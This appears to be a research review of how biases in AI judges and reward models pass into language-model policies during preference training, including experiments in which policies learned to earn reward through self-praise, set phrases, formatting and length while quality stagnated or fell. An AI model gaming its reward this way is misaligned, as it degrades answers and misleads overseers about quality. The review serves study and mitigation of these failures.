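Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train a policy, Qwen3 4B, on the sum of a quality score and a bonus. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each response for quality. Another copy checked for a chosen feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if it was present. The researchers tracked the quality score and the bonus separately during training.

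The experiments used four bonuses: for specific words, a rigid output format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the response's own quality. Each bonus was used in one training run on instruction-following prompts and another on health questions. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to produce the rewarded feature, and its total reward rose while its quality score leveled off or fell.

Separate benchmarks confirmed the damage. In the table, a dash marks a run in which no reward hacking appeared.

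| Training reward | Instruction-following benchmark | Health benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Quality score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Plus bonus for specific words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Plus bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Plus bonus for format | 27.3 | – |
| Plus bonus for blessings | – | 43.2 |

The second row is a useful control because any narrow training can lower a benchmark score. Here, the same training without the bonus raised both scores. Every policy that hacked its reward did worse than this control. Four of the six also ended below the starting model, while the other two improved on it slightly. So a bias can make a policy worse than it was before training, or cancel most of the improvement that training would otherwise have brought.

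The policies' scores did not consistently decline on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which an AI judge compares responses. After instruction-following training with the self-praise bonus, the policy scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the control and 10.3 for the starting model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may favor some of the same features.

The timing fits the covariance rule, under which training strengthens whatever correlates with reward. In the instruction-following runs, hacking began later when the favored feature was less associated with success during the first 60 steps. The favored words were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, and hacking began around step 116. The favored format was somewhat less common in successful answers, and hacking began around step 301. Self-praise was much less common in them, and hacking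 began around step 478. The two runs without hacking may have had too few examples to reinforce. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy seldom produced blessings while following instructions, or the required format while answering health questions.

The 0.5 bonus was large enough that it could make up for a serious failure, since Wang and colleagues counted a quality score above 0.5 as success. Few of the natural biases measured so far look that strong. The experiment also added the bonus to every qualifying response, so it tested an additive bias in scores rather than one confined to near ties.

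In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) planted a bias in preference labels. They signed each response in UltraFeedback with a name and simulated 60 annotators who favored names associated with a particular gender or race, by about 1.0 in log-odds on average. With a bias of this size, the response with the favored kind of name wins roughly 70% of otherwise equal pairs. The policy used both kinds of name equally often before training, but after DPO on these labels it used the favored kind with a probability of 0.96.

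The policy's preference became more lopsided than the labels it was trained on, as expected from the multiplier e^(b/β) when β is small. Ferrara and colleagues also found that DPO lengthened responses when the labels came from human annotators. They used no AI judges, but labels with the same bias should have the same effect whether they come from humans or AI.

### Style drift or a loss of quality?

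Reward hacking can refer to a drift in style or a loss of quality. A policy that changes its signatures has only drifted in style, because signatures don't make an answer better or worse. If the policy follows instructions less well, its answers become less useful.

The drift formulas indicate when a style bias starts to reduce quality. With s_q and s_x as the standard deviations of quality and the surface feature, and ρ as their correlation, the change in average quality under weak optimization has the same sign as

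s_q + ρ·b·s_x.

When b is positive, quality therefore falls only if ρ is below −s_q/(b·s_x). If the bias spreads the scores half as widely as quality does, this threshold is −2. No correlation can be that low, so quality still rises, though perhaps more slowly. If the bias spreads the scores twice as widely as quality does, quality falls when the correlation between the favored feature and quality is below −0.5.

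As a policy's responses become more alike in quality during training, s_q shrinks, which makes the threshold easier to cross. The correlation may also change, since a second paragraph may improve a one-paragraph answer but a tenth probably adds only repetition. Style drift can therefore be harmless for several rounds and then become harmful, even if the judge's bias stays the same.

Whether a drift is harmful may also depend on the task. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, hedged more on all three benchmarks after DPO on pairs labeled from an AI judge's ratings. Phrases such as "seems to be" became 4.1 times as common, "likely" 2.6 times and "possibly" 1.2 times. Longer responses could explain some of the increase, but probably not why it was so uneven.

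This drift runs against the idea that AI judges generally push models toward a confident tone. It could be an improvement if the model now hedges about details it can't make out, or a loss if it hedges about plain facts. Phrase counts can't distinguish these cases. They also don't show that the judge favored hedging itself, because a judge that penalized false claims about images could produce the same change.

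### From skewed labels to a skewed reward model

When developers train a separate reward model, a bias has to pass through it before reaching the policy. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a paper accepted at the ICLR 2026 conference, tested both reward models and AI judges for five features:

- length, from padding
- structure, such as numbered lists
- jargon
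- sycophancy
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones

For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate the feature. For jargon, for example, "healthy blood pressure" might become "hemodynamic homeostasis." They then had the model rewrite the exaggerated answer to remove the feature, and compared the two rewrites. Because both texts had been rewritten, the general side effects of rewriting should mostly cancel out.

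The models favored the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases, with rates of 89.5% for structure and 60.1% for length. Overall, their choices conflicted with the majority of three human raters 39.4% of the time. Among the reward models, structure produced the least conflict, because people liked lists too, while jargon and vagueness produced the most, at over half the cases. The AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

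To look for a cause, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the training data shared by all four reward models. When only one response had a list, that response won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. The five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices on the rewritten pairs, but −0.12 with people's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely too heavily on cues in their training data.

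The models need not have exaggerated those cues, however. A win rate of 54.4% corresponds to 0.18 in log-odds, so a reward model that learned exactly this advantage would score the jargon version 0.18 higher when the content was equal. Since the test counts only which score is higher, the model would choose jargon every time, even though it had fit the slight preference in the labels accurately.

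An advantage of 0.18 for the jargon version could also have a large effect on a policy, since with β at 0.1 it multiplies the odds of that version by almost six. But Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy, and the link they found to the training data is a correlation. Responses with jargon may have won partly because they were better. The reward models' preference for exaggerated versions shrank after further training on pairs in which those versions lost, which is stronger evidence that labels matter.

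#### Adding a few hundred biased pairs

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) changed the labels and measured the effect on a policy. They kept only UltraFeedback pairs in which the two responses' scores differed by more than 1.0 and removed every example that contained lists or bold type. They then added pairs in which the preferred response used one of these formats and the rejected response was the same text without it. They trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B and tested them on 200 pairs that differed only in format.

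| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Reward model prefers list | Reward model prefers bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The 0.70% share amounted to at most about 500 pairs. Such a small share somewhat exaggerates how easily reward models can be biased. Every formatted example had been removed from the data, so the added pairs were the only direct evidence about formatting, and they all favored it. In an ordinary data set, other pairs would favor unformatted responses. The result is most relevant to features that are rare in the training data, since a few consistent labels may decide how the reward model treats them.

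Zhang and colleagues then used the reward models to label a policy's own responses. Llama 3 8B wrote five responses to each of about 59,000 prompts, and the best and worst formed a pair for DPO. The policy used bold type and lists more often after training with any of the four reward models, including the one with no added pairs, which already had a bias toward bold type. The reward model with extra bold pairs increased bold type the most.

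Zhang and colleagues found that repeated rounds of training increased the drift toward more formatting. Starting from a version of Llama 3 8B that used less formatting, they compared a single round of DPO on 60,000 prompts with three rounds of 20,000, in which each new policy wrote the responses for the next round. The first round of 20,000 produced about as much formatting as the single round of 60,000, and the later rounds added considerably more. Reinforcement learning with a continuously updated policy also produced more formatting than the single round of DPO. Responses from an updated policy contain more of the favored format, which gives the reward model more examples of it to select.

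This is good evidence that a bias can pass from labels to a reward model and then to a policy, but it is not evidence that the answers got worse. Zhang and colleagues monitored training with AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as the judge. In their own tests, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version of otherwise identical text 89.5% of the time and the list version about 76% of the time, so a rising win rate could have come from the formatting itself.

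Later work found similar drift without planted pairs. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) shows sample responses from Gemma 2 and Llama 3 before and after DPO on labels from an ordinary reward model. The responses after DPO were longer and had more bold type and paragraph breaks, sometimes more than they needed. These are selected examples, so they do not show how common the change was.

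### Length over successive rounds

The effect of repeated training rounds first drew attention in models that judge their own work. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B on a small set of human-written examples, then had it write four responses to each new prompt and score them out of 5. They paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses for DPO, discarding the pair if the scores were equal, and then repeated the process with the improved model.

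| Model | Average length | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Math problems (GSM8K) | Science questions (ARC-Challenge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,092 | 9.9% | 6.78 | 60.3% | 57.5% |
| After one round | 1,552 | 15.4% | 7.01 | 59.3% | 54.5% |
| After two rounds | 2,552 | 20.4% | 7.25 | 57.7% | 53.1% |

Responses became 2.3 times as long while the win rate doubled. GPT-4 judged both the win rate and MT-Bench, so these gains could have been inflated if GPT-4 and the training judge were both biased toward longer responses. The scores in the last two columns, which come from tests with known answers, both fell modestly. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at about 69%. Yuan and colleagues describe performance on such tests as roughly maintained and note that their training prompts had little to do with these skills.

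A small human evaluation supported the gains. Three of the paper's authors, who did not know which model had written which response, compared each version with a baseline on 50 prompts, and the advantage grew with each training round. Fifty prompts are few, and people, like AI judges, can favor longer answers, but the result suggests that the improvement was not all reward hacking. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking could occur in their setup.

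Experiments with other models produced clearer signs that increased length was harmful. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) applied repeated DPO to 7B models. Without a length penalty, average response length reached about 5,600 by the third round, nearly three times GPT-4's 2,000. The ordinary win rate rose rapidly, but the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how a model would do if length gave it no advantage, was only 12%. The paper reports that the responses contained meaningless repetition and needlessly complex reasoning.

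*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) ran three rounds of DPO on an AI judge's labels, starting from a version of Llama 3 8B that had already been through DPO. The length-controlled win rate was 20.3% after the first round, 21.8% after the second and 16.9% after the third. The ordinary win rate fell less in the last round, from 22.4% to 19.8%, so it understated the decline. Judge bias may have caused the drop, but so may reusing the same prompts in every round. The paper suggests that new prompts might have prevented it.

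Longer text can also accompany real improvement. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), models judged the steps of their own mathematical reasoning. Over successive rounds, the 72B models wrote fewer but longer steps, and their mathematical ability improved. Since math answers are right or wrong, this improvement is much harder to attribute to a judge's preferences. The change in the steps either did no harm or helped improve the reasoning.

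### A case without clear reward hacking

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) report "no consistent evidence" of reward hacking in repeated DPO. Their policy was an 8B Llama model from the Tulu 3 project, and their judge was a Skywork reward model. They first trained the policy on UltraFeedback. To train a second version, they had the policy write 16 new responses to each prompt and used the response the judge scored highest, old or new, as the winner. They then repeated the process, starting from the second version, to train a third.

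The reward model preferred the third version to the first on 58.6% of validation prompts. Because the same model had chosen the training responses, Kim and colleagues also ran four benchmarks:

| Version | MMLU (knowledge) | TruthfulQA (avoiding false beliefs) | GSM8K (math) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 64.0% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| One round of improved winners | 62.9% | 55.2% | 80.8% | 76.2% |
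| Two rounds of improved winners | 61.6% | 57.1% | 77.0% | 68.6% |

Kim and colleagues call general performance "largely stable." This fits the results after one round fairly well, since math and instruction-following held steady while the other two scores slipped. After two rounds, all four scores were below those of the first version, and instruction-following had dropped by 7.6 points, which looks more like an early loss of quality than no effect.

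The drop still doesn't prove reward hacking. The third version had trained for longer than the first, and further training can weaken skills that the training data doesn't cover. To isolate the judge's influence, the experiment would need a control like the one in Wang and colleagues' study, with the same amount of training but a less biased reward.

The benchmark results also don't rule out style drift, because a policy can become wordier or use more lists without getting more math problems wrong. There is some reason to expect such drift, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models trained on the Skywork data strongly preferred responses with exaggerated features. One of those models was the same size and from the same family as Kim and colleagues' judge. Measuring length and formatting across the three versions would show whether those preferences affected the policy.

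## Are close pairs to blame, or would clear pairs teach the same bias?

Filtering out close pairs does not reliably stop a policy from drifting. Yuan and colleagues' policy became wordier even though they paired the highest-scoring responses with the lowest-scoring ones. Zhang and colleagues' policy came to use more formatting even though they had filtered close pairs out of their reward models' data. Some close pairs probably remained in both pipelines, and neither study ran a matching experiment without the filter. But the results suggest that a bias can reach the policy other than through close pairs.

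One rival explanation is that clear pairs teach the bias. Better responses are often longer, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself. A second is that, as training continues, the policy may write responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, and their scores can be badly wrong however the close pairs were labeled. A third is that close pairs are mostly harmless, because two responses from one policy may be so alike in length and style that a judge's bias has little effect on which one it prefers. Any drift would then have to come from elsewhere.

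The table shows how the policy's drift toward a favored feature should change under each account.

| Account | Remove close pairs | Relabel them at random | Mark them as ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close pairs carry the bias | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Clear pairs carry the bias | Stays the same or rises | Falls | Falls |
| The policy leaves the training data | Little change | Little change, perhaps slower | Little change, perhaps slower |
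| Close pairs are too alike | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Labeling close pairs at random or marking them as ties can't show which of the first two accounts is right. Both methods remove the judge's bias from those pairs, but they also teach the model that length doesn't decide them, which counteracts a length bias from any source. Removing the close pairs is a better test. Even then, if the bias is additive, the near-tie account implies that removing them should slow the drift without reducing its final size.

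### How clear pairs can teach a bias

Suppose a fair judge compares two explanations of why ice floats. The better one is longer because it has an extra sentence describing the open lattice of molecules. A reward model that recognized good explanations perfectly would not need length to predict which response won, but real reward models recognize them imperfectly, so length improves their predictions.

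Let s_d be the standard deviation of the quality gaps, and let ρ be the correlation between quality gaps and length gaps. Once the model knows the lengths, some uncertainty about quality remains, and K is the share of it that the model resolves by reading the content. If everything follows a normal distribution, the model's best estimate of the quality gap rises by

(1 − K)·ρ·s_d

for each standard deviation of length. With s_d = 2, ρ = 0.3 and K = 0.5, the rise is 0.3. The model's remaining uncertainty shrinks the weight to about 0.23 in log-odds, but that is still more than the 0.163 that Katoch and colleagues estimated for GPT-4. Here the judge has no taste for length at all.

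Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study this problem for DPO in *Selective Tie Learning*. In their analysis, an irrelevant feature can predict the winner directly, or it can accompany a relevant feature that does. Both patterns come from the data's source, so collecting more pairs from that source does not remove the bias. Ties can reduce the bias if the two responses differ only in irrelevant features and a coin flip picks the winner.

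To see why, let m be the score margin by which the policy currently favors the longer response. Averaged over the two possible labels, a tie changes the weight on length in proportion to

(1/2 − σ(m))·f.

When the policy has no preference, m is zero and random labels on close pairs produce no average push. When the policy favors the longer response, they push it toward brevity, which counteracts a bias the model has picked up from other pairs.

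If the judge is biased, σ(b·f) replaces 1/2 in this expression, and the push is zero when m equals b·f. Close pairs then move the model's weight on length toward the judge's bias, which may lower it. For example, if training on clear pairs alone would give a weight of 0.23 and the judge's bias on ties is 0.163, adding the close pairs lowers the weight even though their labels are biased, so removing them would make the policy wordier.

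Moya and colleagues tested random tie labels on Llama 3.2 1B by having it recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating largely determine the better hotel. Seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, tend to favor the better hotel in training and the worse one in testing. With 500 randomly chosen ties added to the training data, the model picked the better hotel 74.6% of the time. With the 500 ties on which the original policy had the strongest preferences, the figure was 92.1%. In a second task, where the irrelevant feature was the number of emojis, the figures were 59.3% and 68.4%. The better results with strong-preference ties fit the formula, in which a larger margin produces a stronger correction.

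These experiments show that clear pairs can teach a bias on their own. But the researchers planted the correlations, so the experiments don't show how much of the bias in ordinary preference data arises this way.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a paper on updating a model's factual knowledge, appears to disagree about random labels, but the two accounts are compatible. It says that random labels leave the clear pairs' bias in place, while labeling every tie in the same direction adds a new bias, which its method uses to cancel the old one. Randomly labeled ties don't push the policy in either direction at the start of training, when it has no preference, so they can't cancel the clear pairs' first push toward length. They can counteract that push only after it has taken effect.

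#### Evidence from ordinary preference data

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of length bias in reward models based on Llama 7B. They tracked how strongly each model separated the two responses in every training pair. For most pairs, the separation stayed near zero, so the model learned little from them. When a model separated a pair confidently, it usually favored the longer response, whether or not that was correct. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small set of easy pairs teaches the models to rely on length.

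They tested this by training new reward models on roughly half of the data, keeping pairs where the original model had low confidence. They then trained a policy with each reward model. The table shows the correlation between reward and length among eight responses to the same prompt, then the policy's average response length in tokens.

| Data set | Correlation, all pairs | Correlation, low-confidence pairs | Length before training | Length after, all pairs | Length after, low-confidence pairs |
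|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human labels) | 0.72 | 0.67 | 100 | 230 | 141 |
| Stack Exchange (votes) | 0.55 | 0.31 | 203 | 257 | 244 |
| RLCD (constructed pairs) | 0.67 | 0.57 | 59 | 94 | 97 |

Dropping the easy pairs reduced the correlation in all three data sets, but it remained substantial, so both easy and close pairs may have contributed to the bias. However, low confidence is only a rough stand-in for a near tie, because a 7B model may be unsure about a pair that people find easy.

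In the RLCD data, a model wrote the preferred response under a prompt meant to produce a good answer and the rejected one under a prompt meant to produce a bad answer. No judge compared the two. The preferred response was longer in 63.1% of pairs, so the length bias in these labels cannot have come from a judge's choices on ties.

Singhal and colleagues also balanced each data set so that, for any given difference in length, the longer response won as often as it lost. This brought the correlation close to zero for WebGPT and Stack Exchange, but only to 0.62 for RLCD. In RLCD, the reward model may have linked length to other features of better responses, as Moya and colleagues' second mechanism would predict, or it may have favored length before training.

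*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports a related problem in data from one fixed pair of models. If one model supplies the preferred responses and the other the rejected ones, any habit that distinguishes the models also distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones. When a small OLMo 2 model was trained on such pairs, its reward margin rose without a matching improvement in performance. In the paper's comparison, these pairs caused more trouble than pairs drawn from a varied pool of models and labeled by a judge.

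Length is sometimes a valid clue, though. *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites work that attributes the preference for length partly to how much information a response contains. To isolate verbosity, the paper uses math questions, whose correct answers can be short or long, and tests whether length alone can make a reward model prefer an incorrect answer.

### Could the problem lie outside the training data?

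A reward model learns from a limited range of responses. Suppose its training responses are 50 to 300 words long, and more detail usually helps within that range. The model may keep rewarding extra length at 800 words, where the added text is repetition. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality overoptimization. Correcting every near-tie label in the training data might do nothing to prevent it.

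DPO has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues prove that the DPO loss constrains a policy only on responses that appear in the training distribution. Suppose a policy gives two such responses probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. A policy that gives them 0.03 and 0.01 has the same loss, because the ratio between them is unchanged. The first policy leaves a probability of 0.6 for all other responses and the second leaves 0.96, and the loss does not constrain which of those responses receive it.

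In practice, how the model generalizes determines which responses become more likely. Kim and colleagues trained a model for one step on a single pair and found that the probability of an unrelated response barely changed, while that of a response similar in meaning to the winner rose. A policy can therefore move toward responses that no one has labeled, and a bias in the labels may influence which ones.

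Some of the reward hacking in the previous section fits this account better than the near-tie account. In most of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the judge scored one response at a time, so there were no pair labels for a bias to decide. The stronger judge's scores rose for a while before they fell, as we would expect if the policy gradually moved toward responses the training judge scored unreliably. A bias already present in ordinary pairs should affect the policy from the start, as length bias did in the first round of Yuan and colleagues' training.

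In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) give a more direct example of how a reward model's weakness can stay hidden until a policy reaches it. They trained Llama 3.2 3B against a fixed reward model with no length penalty, a moderate one or a strong one, with four random seeds each. Without a penalty, the policy's expressed confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their starting levels. With a penalty, its responses became shorter but overconfident, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, did not change.

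The reward model and its training labels were the same in every run, so a change in the labels can't explain the difference. The penalty changed which responses the policy tried, and this exposed it to a different weakness in the reward. The experiment doesn't show where that weakness came from, and the reward model could have learned it from biased labels on either close or clear pairs.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that developers cannot tell from scores on a fixed set of test responses whether they have removed a bias or merely redirected the policy toward another one, even if they know the true quality of every response. A judge's bias on ordinary pairs may therefore poorly predict what the policy eventually learns, so an experiment on near-ties also has to measure the reward on responses from the trained policy.

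### Are two responses from one policy too alike?

A pair can directly teach a model about length only if the two responses differ in length. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows this for DPO with a simplified policy, in which each update is a positive number multiplied by the difference between the two responses' features. If both ice answers have 40 words, no label on the pair can directly teach the policy to write longer answers.

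An experiment by Singhal and colleagues can be used to roughly estimate how much a policy's responses vary in length. They sampled eight responses to each prompt and kept the longest, which raised the average length from 100 to 141 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 249 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 117 on RLCD. If lengths are normally distributed, the longest of eight responses is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. Two random responses to the same prompt would then differ by about 33 tokens on WebGPT (33% of the average length), 36 on Stack Exchange (18%) and 46 on RLCD (78%).

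Many judges can notice differences that large, but they don't always matter. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges favored length no more than people did when two responses differed in length by less than 25%. Many Stack Exchange pairs would fall in that range, but many RLCD pairs would not. Responses of equal quality may also be more alike than the estimate suggests, because it covers all pairs. Newer policies may vary less than these 2023 models, especially after reinforcement learning.

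A more recent experiment suggests that training a policy on pairs of its own responses can still make them longer. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, studied Direct Nash Optimization, a form of repeated DPO. GPT-4o normally rated five responses from the policy and one that GPT-4o had written. When the researchers left out GPT-4o's response, so that every pair came from the policy, average length rose from 2,237 characters before training to 2,648 afterward. But the method normally required the ratings in a pair to differ by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 6, so most of these pairs were not near ties.

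The third account may therefore hold for some tasks and policies, but probably not for all of them. It is most plausible for tasks such as translation, where the source text largely determines the length of the answer.

### What happens when the share of close pairs changes?

Chen and colleagues added close pairs to DPO's training data and measured the effect. For translation, they had BLOOMZ, a 7B model, write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a close pair. For summarization, they trained Pythia-2.8B and used an earlier DPO model to identify the closest pair for each prompt.

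Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered performance on all three test sets. It also kept the policy closer to its starting point, but that doesn't explain the drop, because policies trained with the ties usually did worse even when Chen and colleagues compared them with policies trained without ties that had moved equally far.

They then tried two versions of DPO that account for ties. In one, the probability that A beats B is σ(m − α), where m is the score margin in favor of A and α is a threshold. With α at about 1.1, two equally good responses each win 25% of the time and tie the other 50%. Training on a pair marked as a tie pushes its margin toward zero. Both versions performed about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone and moved the policy less.

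The margins on new tied pairs are better evidence for deciding between the rival accounts. After DPO on clear pairs alone, at β = 0.1, these margins had a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 13.2. A margin of 13 in either direction means near certainty, so the policy had learned strong preferences between translations that measured equal in quality, without training on any tied pairs. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO reduced the standard deviation to 4.8, and the version with a threshold reduced it to 1.3.

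This partly supports the view that clear pairs can teach the same bias. Training on clear pairs can make a policy strongly favor one response in a tied pair, and training on ties can weaken that preference. But Chen and colleagues didn't measure length or style, so the policy may not have consistently favored any particular kind of response. Their labels also came mostly from an automatic metric rather than an AI judge.

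#### Filtering by score gap

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided UltraFeedback's pairs into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings. About half of the pairs have a gap below 1.0. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B with DPO separately on 5,000 pairs from each group. The model trained on the widest gaps performed best, and the one trained on the narrowest performed worst.

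That result doesn't distinguish between the accounts. Labels on close pairs contain less information about quality, so training on them should help less whether or not the judge is biased. Close pairs can also cause likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both responses. Pang and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the poor results, and displacement can happen without a biased judge.

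Tsai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with five different minimum gaps in GPT-4o's ratings and reported length as well as quality. GPT-4o also judged the comparisons for the final win rates.

| Minimum gap | Training pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 36.6% | 2,978 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 37.7% | 2,931 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 39.0% | 2,619 |
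| 4 | 13,575 | 37.4% | 2,551 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 38.1% | 2,542 |

The overall result fits the near-tie account better than the individual steps do. Stricter filtering led to shorter responses with almost no change in the win rate. But raising the minimum gap from 1 to 2 removed about 93,000 of the closest pairs and shortened responses by only 47 characters. Raising it from 2 to 3 removed about 30,000 clearer pairs and shortened them by 312. If close pairs were causing the growth in length, the first step should have had the larger effect.

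Fewer pairs also meant fewer training updates, which could explain much of the decline in length. Training on only the 1,815 clearest pairs still made responses 14% longer than the starting model's, so some growth occurred without close pairs. Tsai and colleagues ran each setting once, so none of these differences is firmly established. Elsewhere in the study, two runs of the full method in different configurations produced average lengths of 3,786 and 5,324 characters.

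None of these experiments measures both an AI judge's bias on close pairs and the drift caused by training on its labels. Tsai and colleagues measured length but not GPT-4o's bias. Singhal and colleagues measured the reward models' bias and the policies' length, but their labels did not come from an AI judge.

### How can close pairs help if their labels are biased?

Pang and colleagues improved their AlpacaEval results by using close pairs for supervised training instead of DPO. They first applied DPO to the clearer pairs, then trained the model on the preferred responses from the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps. Compared with DPO on all pairs, this raised Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 9.4% to 14.4% and its ordinary win rate from 16.8% to 36.7%. However, its Arena-Hard score fell from 20.4% to 16.6%.

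A biased label does less damage in supervised training than in DPO because supervised training doesn't use the rejected response. If both responses are good, the model can learn from whichever one the judge picked. DPO trains the model on the difference between them.

For example, suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good responses 54% of the time, and the two differ by 50 words. The preferred responses are on average only two words longer than all the responses, so imitating them adds little length. But if DPO fits the same labels exactly with β at 0.1, it multiplies the odds of the longer response by about five.

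Pang and colleagues infer from win rates that the supervised stage counteracts overly long responses. The stage raised the length-controlled win rate compared with discarding the close pairs, with little loss in the ordinary win rate, which fits their explanation. But the gap between the two rates was 22 points with the stage and 7 points with DPO on all pairs, which suggests that the stage led to longer responses.

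The benefit was also limited to the closest pairs. When the gap cutoff for the supervised stage was raised from 0.5 to 1.0 and 1.5, the length-controlled win rate fell to 6.5% and 3.8%, respectively. Pairs with moderate gaps probably contain useful information about which response is better, and supervised training on the winner alone discards it.

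## Which remedies work, and what do they reveal about the cause?

If a judge's biases on close pairs cause a policy to drift, removing those biases from the labels should reduce the drift. Each remedy therefore also tests whether the biases are the cause, but the test is often weak because many remedies leave the biases in the labels or change other things at the same time.

### Ties and order swapping

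The simplest remedy is to let the judge call a tie, but many judges rarely do. Soumik gave five judges that option on 400 MT-Bench pairs, 24% of which people had labeled as ties. Claude Sonnet 4 matched that rate, while the other four called ties on only 3–4% of pairs.

A judge that used the tie option more often could still apply it to the wrong pairs. Suppose a judge with a length bias of 0.5 calls a tie whenever d + b·f is between −0.3 and 0.3. If two answers are equally good but differ in length by one standard deviation, the total is 0.5 and the longer one wins. If the shorter answer is better by 0.5, the total is zero and the judge calls a tie. The option mostly removes near-ties between answers of similar length, which carried little information about length anyway.

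A second approach is to show each pair in both orders and accept a verdict only if the same response wins twice. Like shuffling, this deals with position bias but not with a consistent bias toward longer responses.

In fact, discarding the reversed verdicts leaves the surplus of wins for longer responses exactly where it was. Let P₁ be the probability that the longer response wins when shown first, and P₂ the probability that it wins when shown second. If the judge labels each pair once, in random order, the longer response's expected wins minus losses per pair are

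P₁ + P₂ − 1.

If the developer keeps only the pairs with consistent verdicts, the expected surplus per original pair is also P₁ + P₂ − 1, because each discarded pair had one verdict for the longer response and one for the shorter, which canceled each other.

Keeping only the pairs on which a judge picks the same response in both orders removes random disagreement but not length bias. Suppose a judge sees 10,000 ties and picks the longer response 62% of the time in either order. If its two verdicts on a pair are independent, the longer response wins twice in about 3,844 pairs and the shorter one in about 1,444. The surplus of 2,400 is the same as without the filter, but the longer response now wins 73% of the remaining labels. If a policy trained on these labels still became wordier, that would not be evidence against the near-tie account.

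Recording reversals as ties is more promising, provided the training method can use ties. Chen and colleagues' experiments showed that training on a tie pulls the policy's preference between the two responses toward zero. In Soumik's tests, recording reversals as ties raised the share of ties to 13–21% for the four judges that had seldom called them. It changed the formatting bias scores by at most 0.06 and the length bias scores by at most 0.16, on a scale from −1 to +1.

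Agreement with human labels on MT-Bench rose for all five judges, by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, but only the largest gain was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On LLMBar, which pairs a clearly better response with a superficially appealing one, agreement fell for all five judges, by up to 11.1 points, as correct verdicts turned into ties. A developer who applies this rule to every pair therefore loses useful labels on pairs where one response is clearly better.

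### Several judges

Averaging over judges removes the errors they make independently. Suppose each judge's error has variance v, and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The average of m judges then has an error variance of

v · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

With a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than half.

Majority voting can strengthen a bias that judges share. If five judges each pick the longer of two tied responses 60% of the time, independently of one another, the majority picks it 68% of the time. Averaging their votes into a soft label keeps the mean preference for the longer response at 60%.

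Judges' biases offset each other when they point in different directions. Weighting Soumik's five judges equally would give a length bias score of +0.18, compared with +0.44 for the most biased judge, because two of the five slightly preferred shorter responses. The formatting score would still be +0.53, because all five favored markdown. The panel would therefore be a fair remedy for length bias but a poor one for formatting bias.

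Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, looked directly for biases shared across six LLM judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B. They modeled each judge's log-odds as a multiple of the human preference plus a weighted sum of several dozen features, such as length, sentiment and formatting. The weights therefore describe how a judge departs from people, not from true quality.

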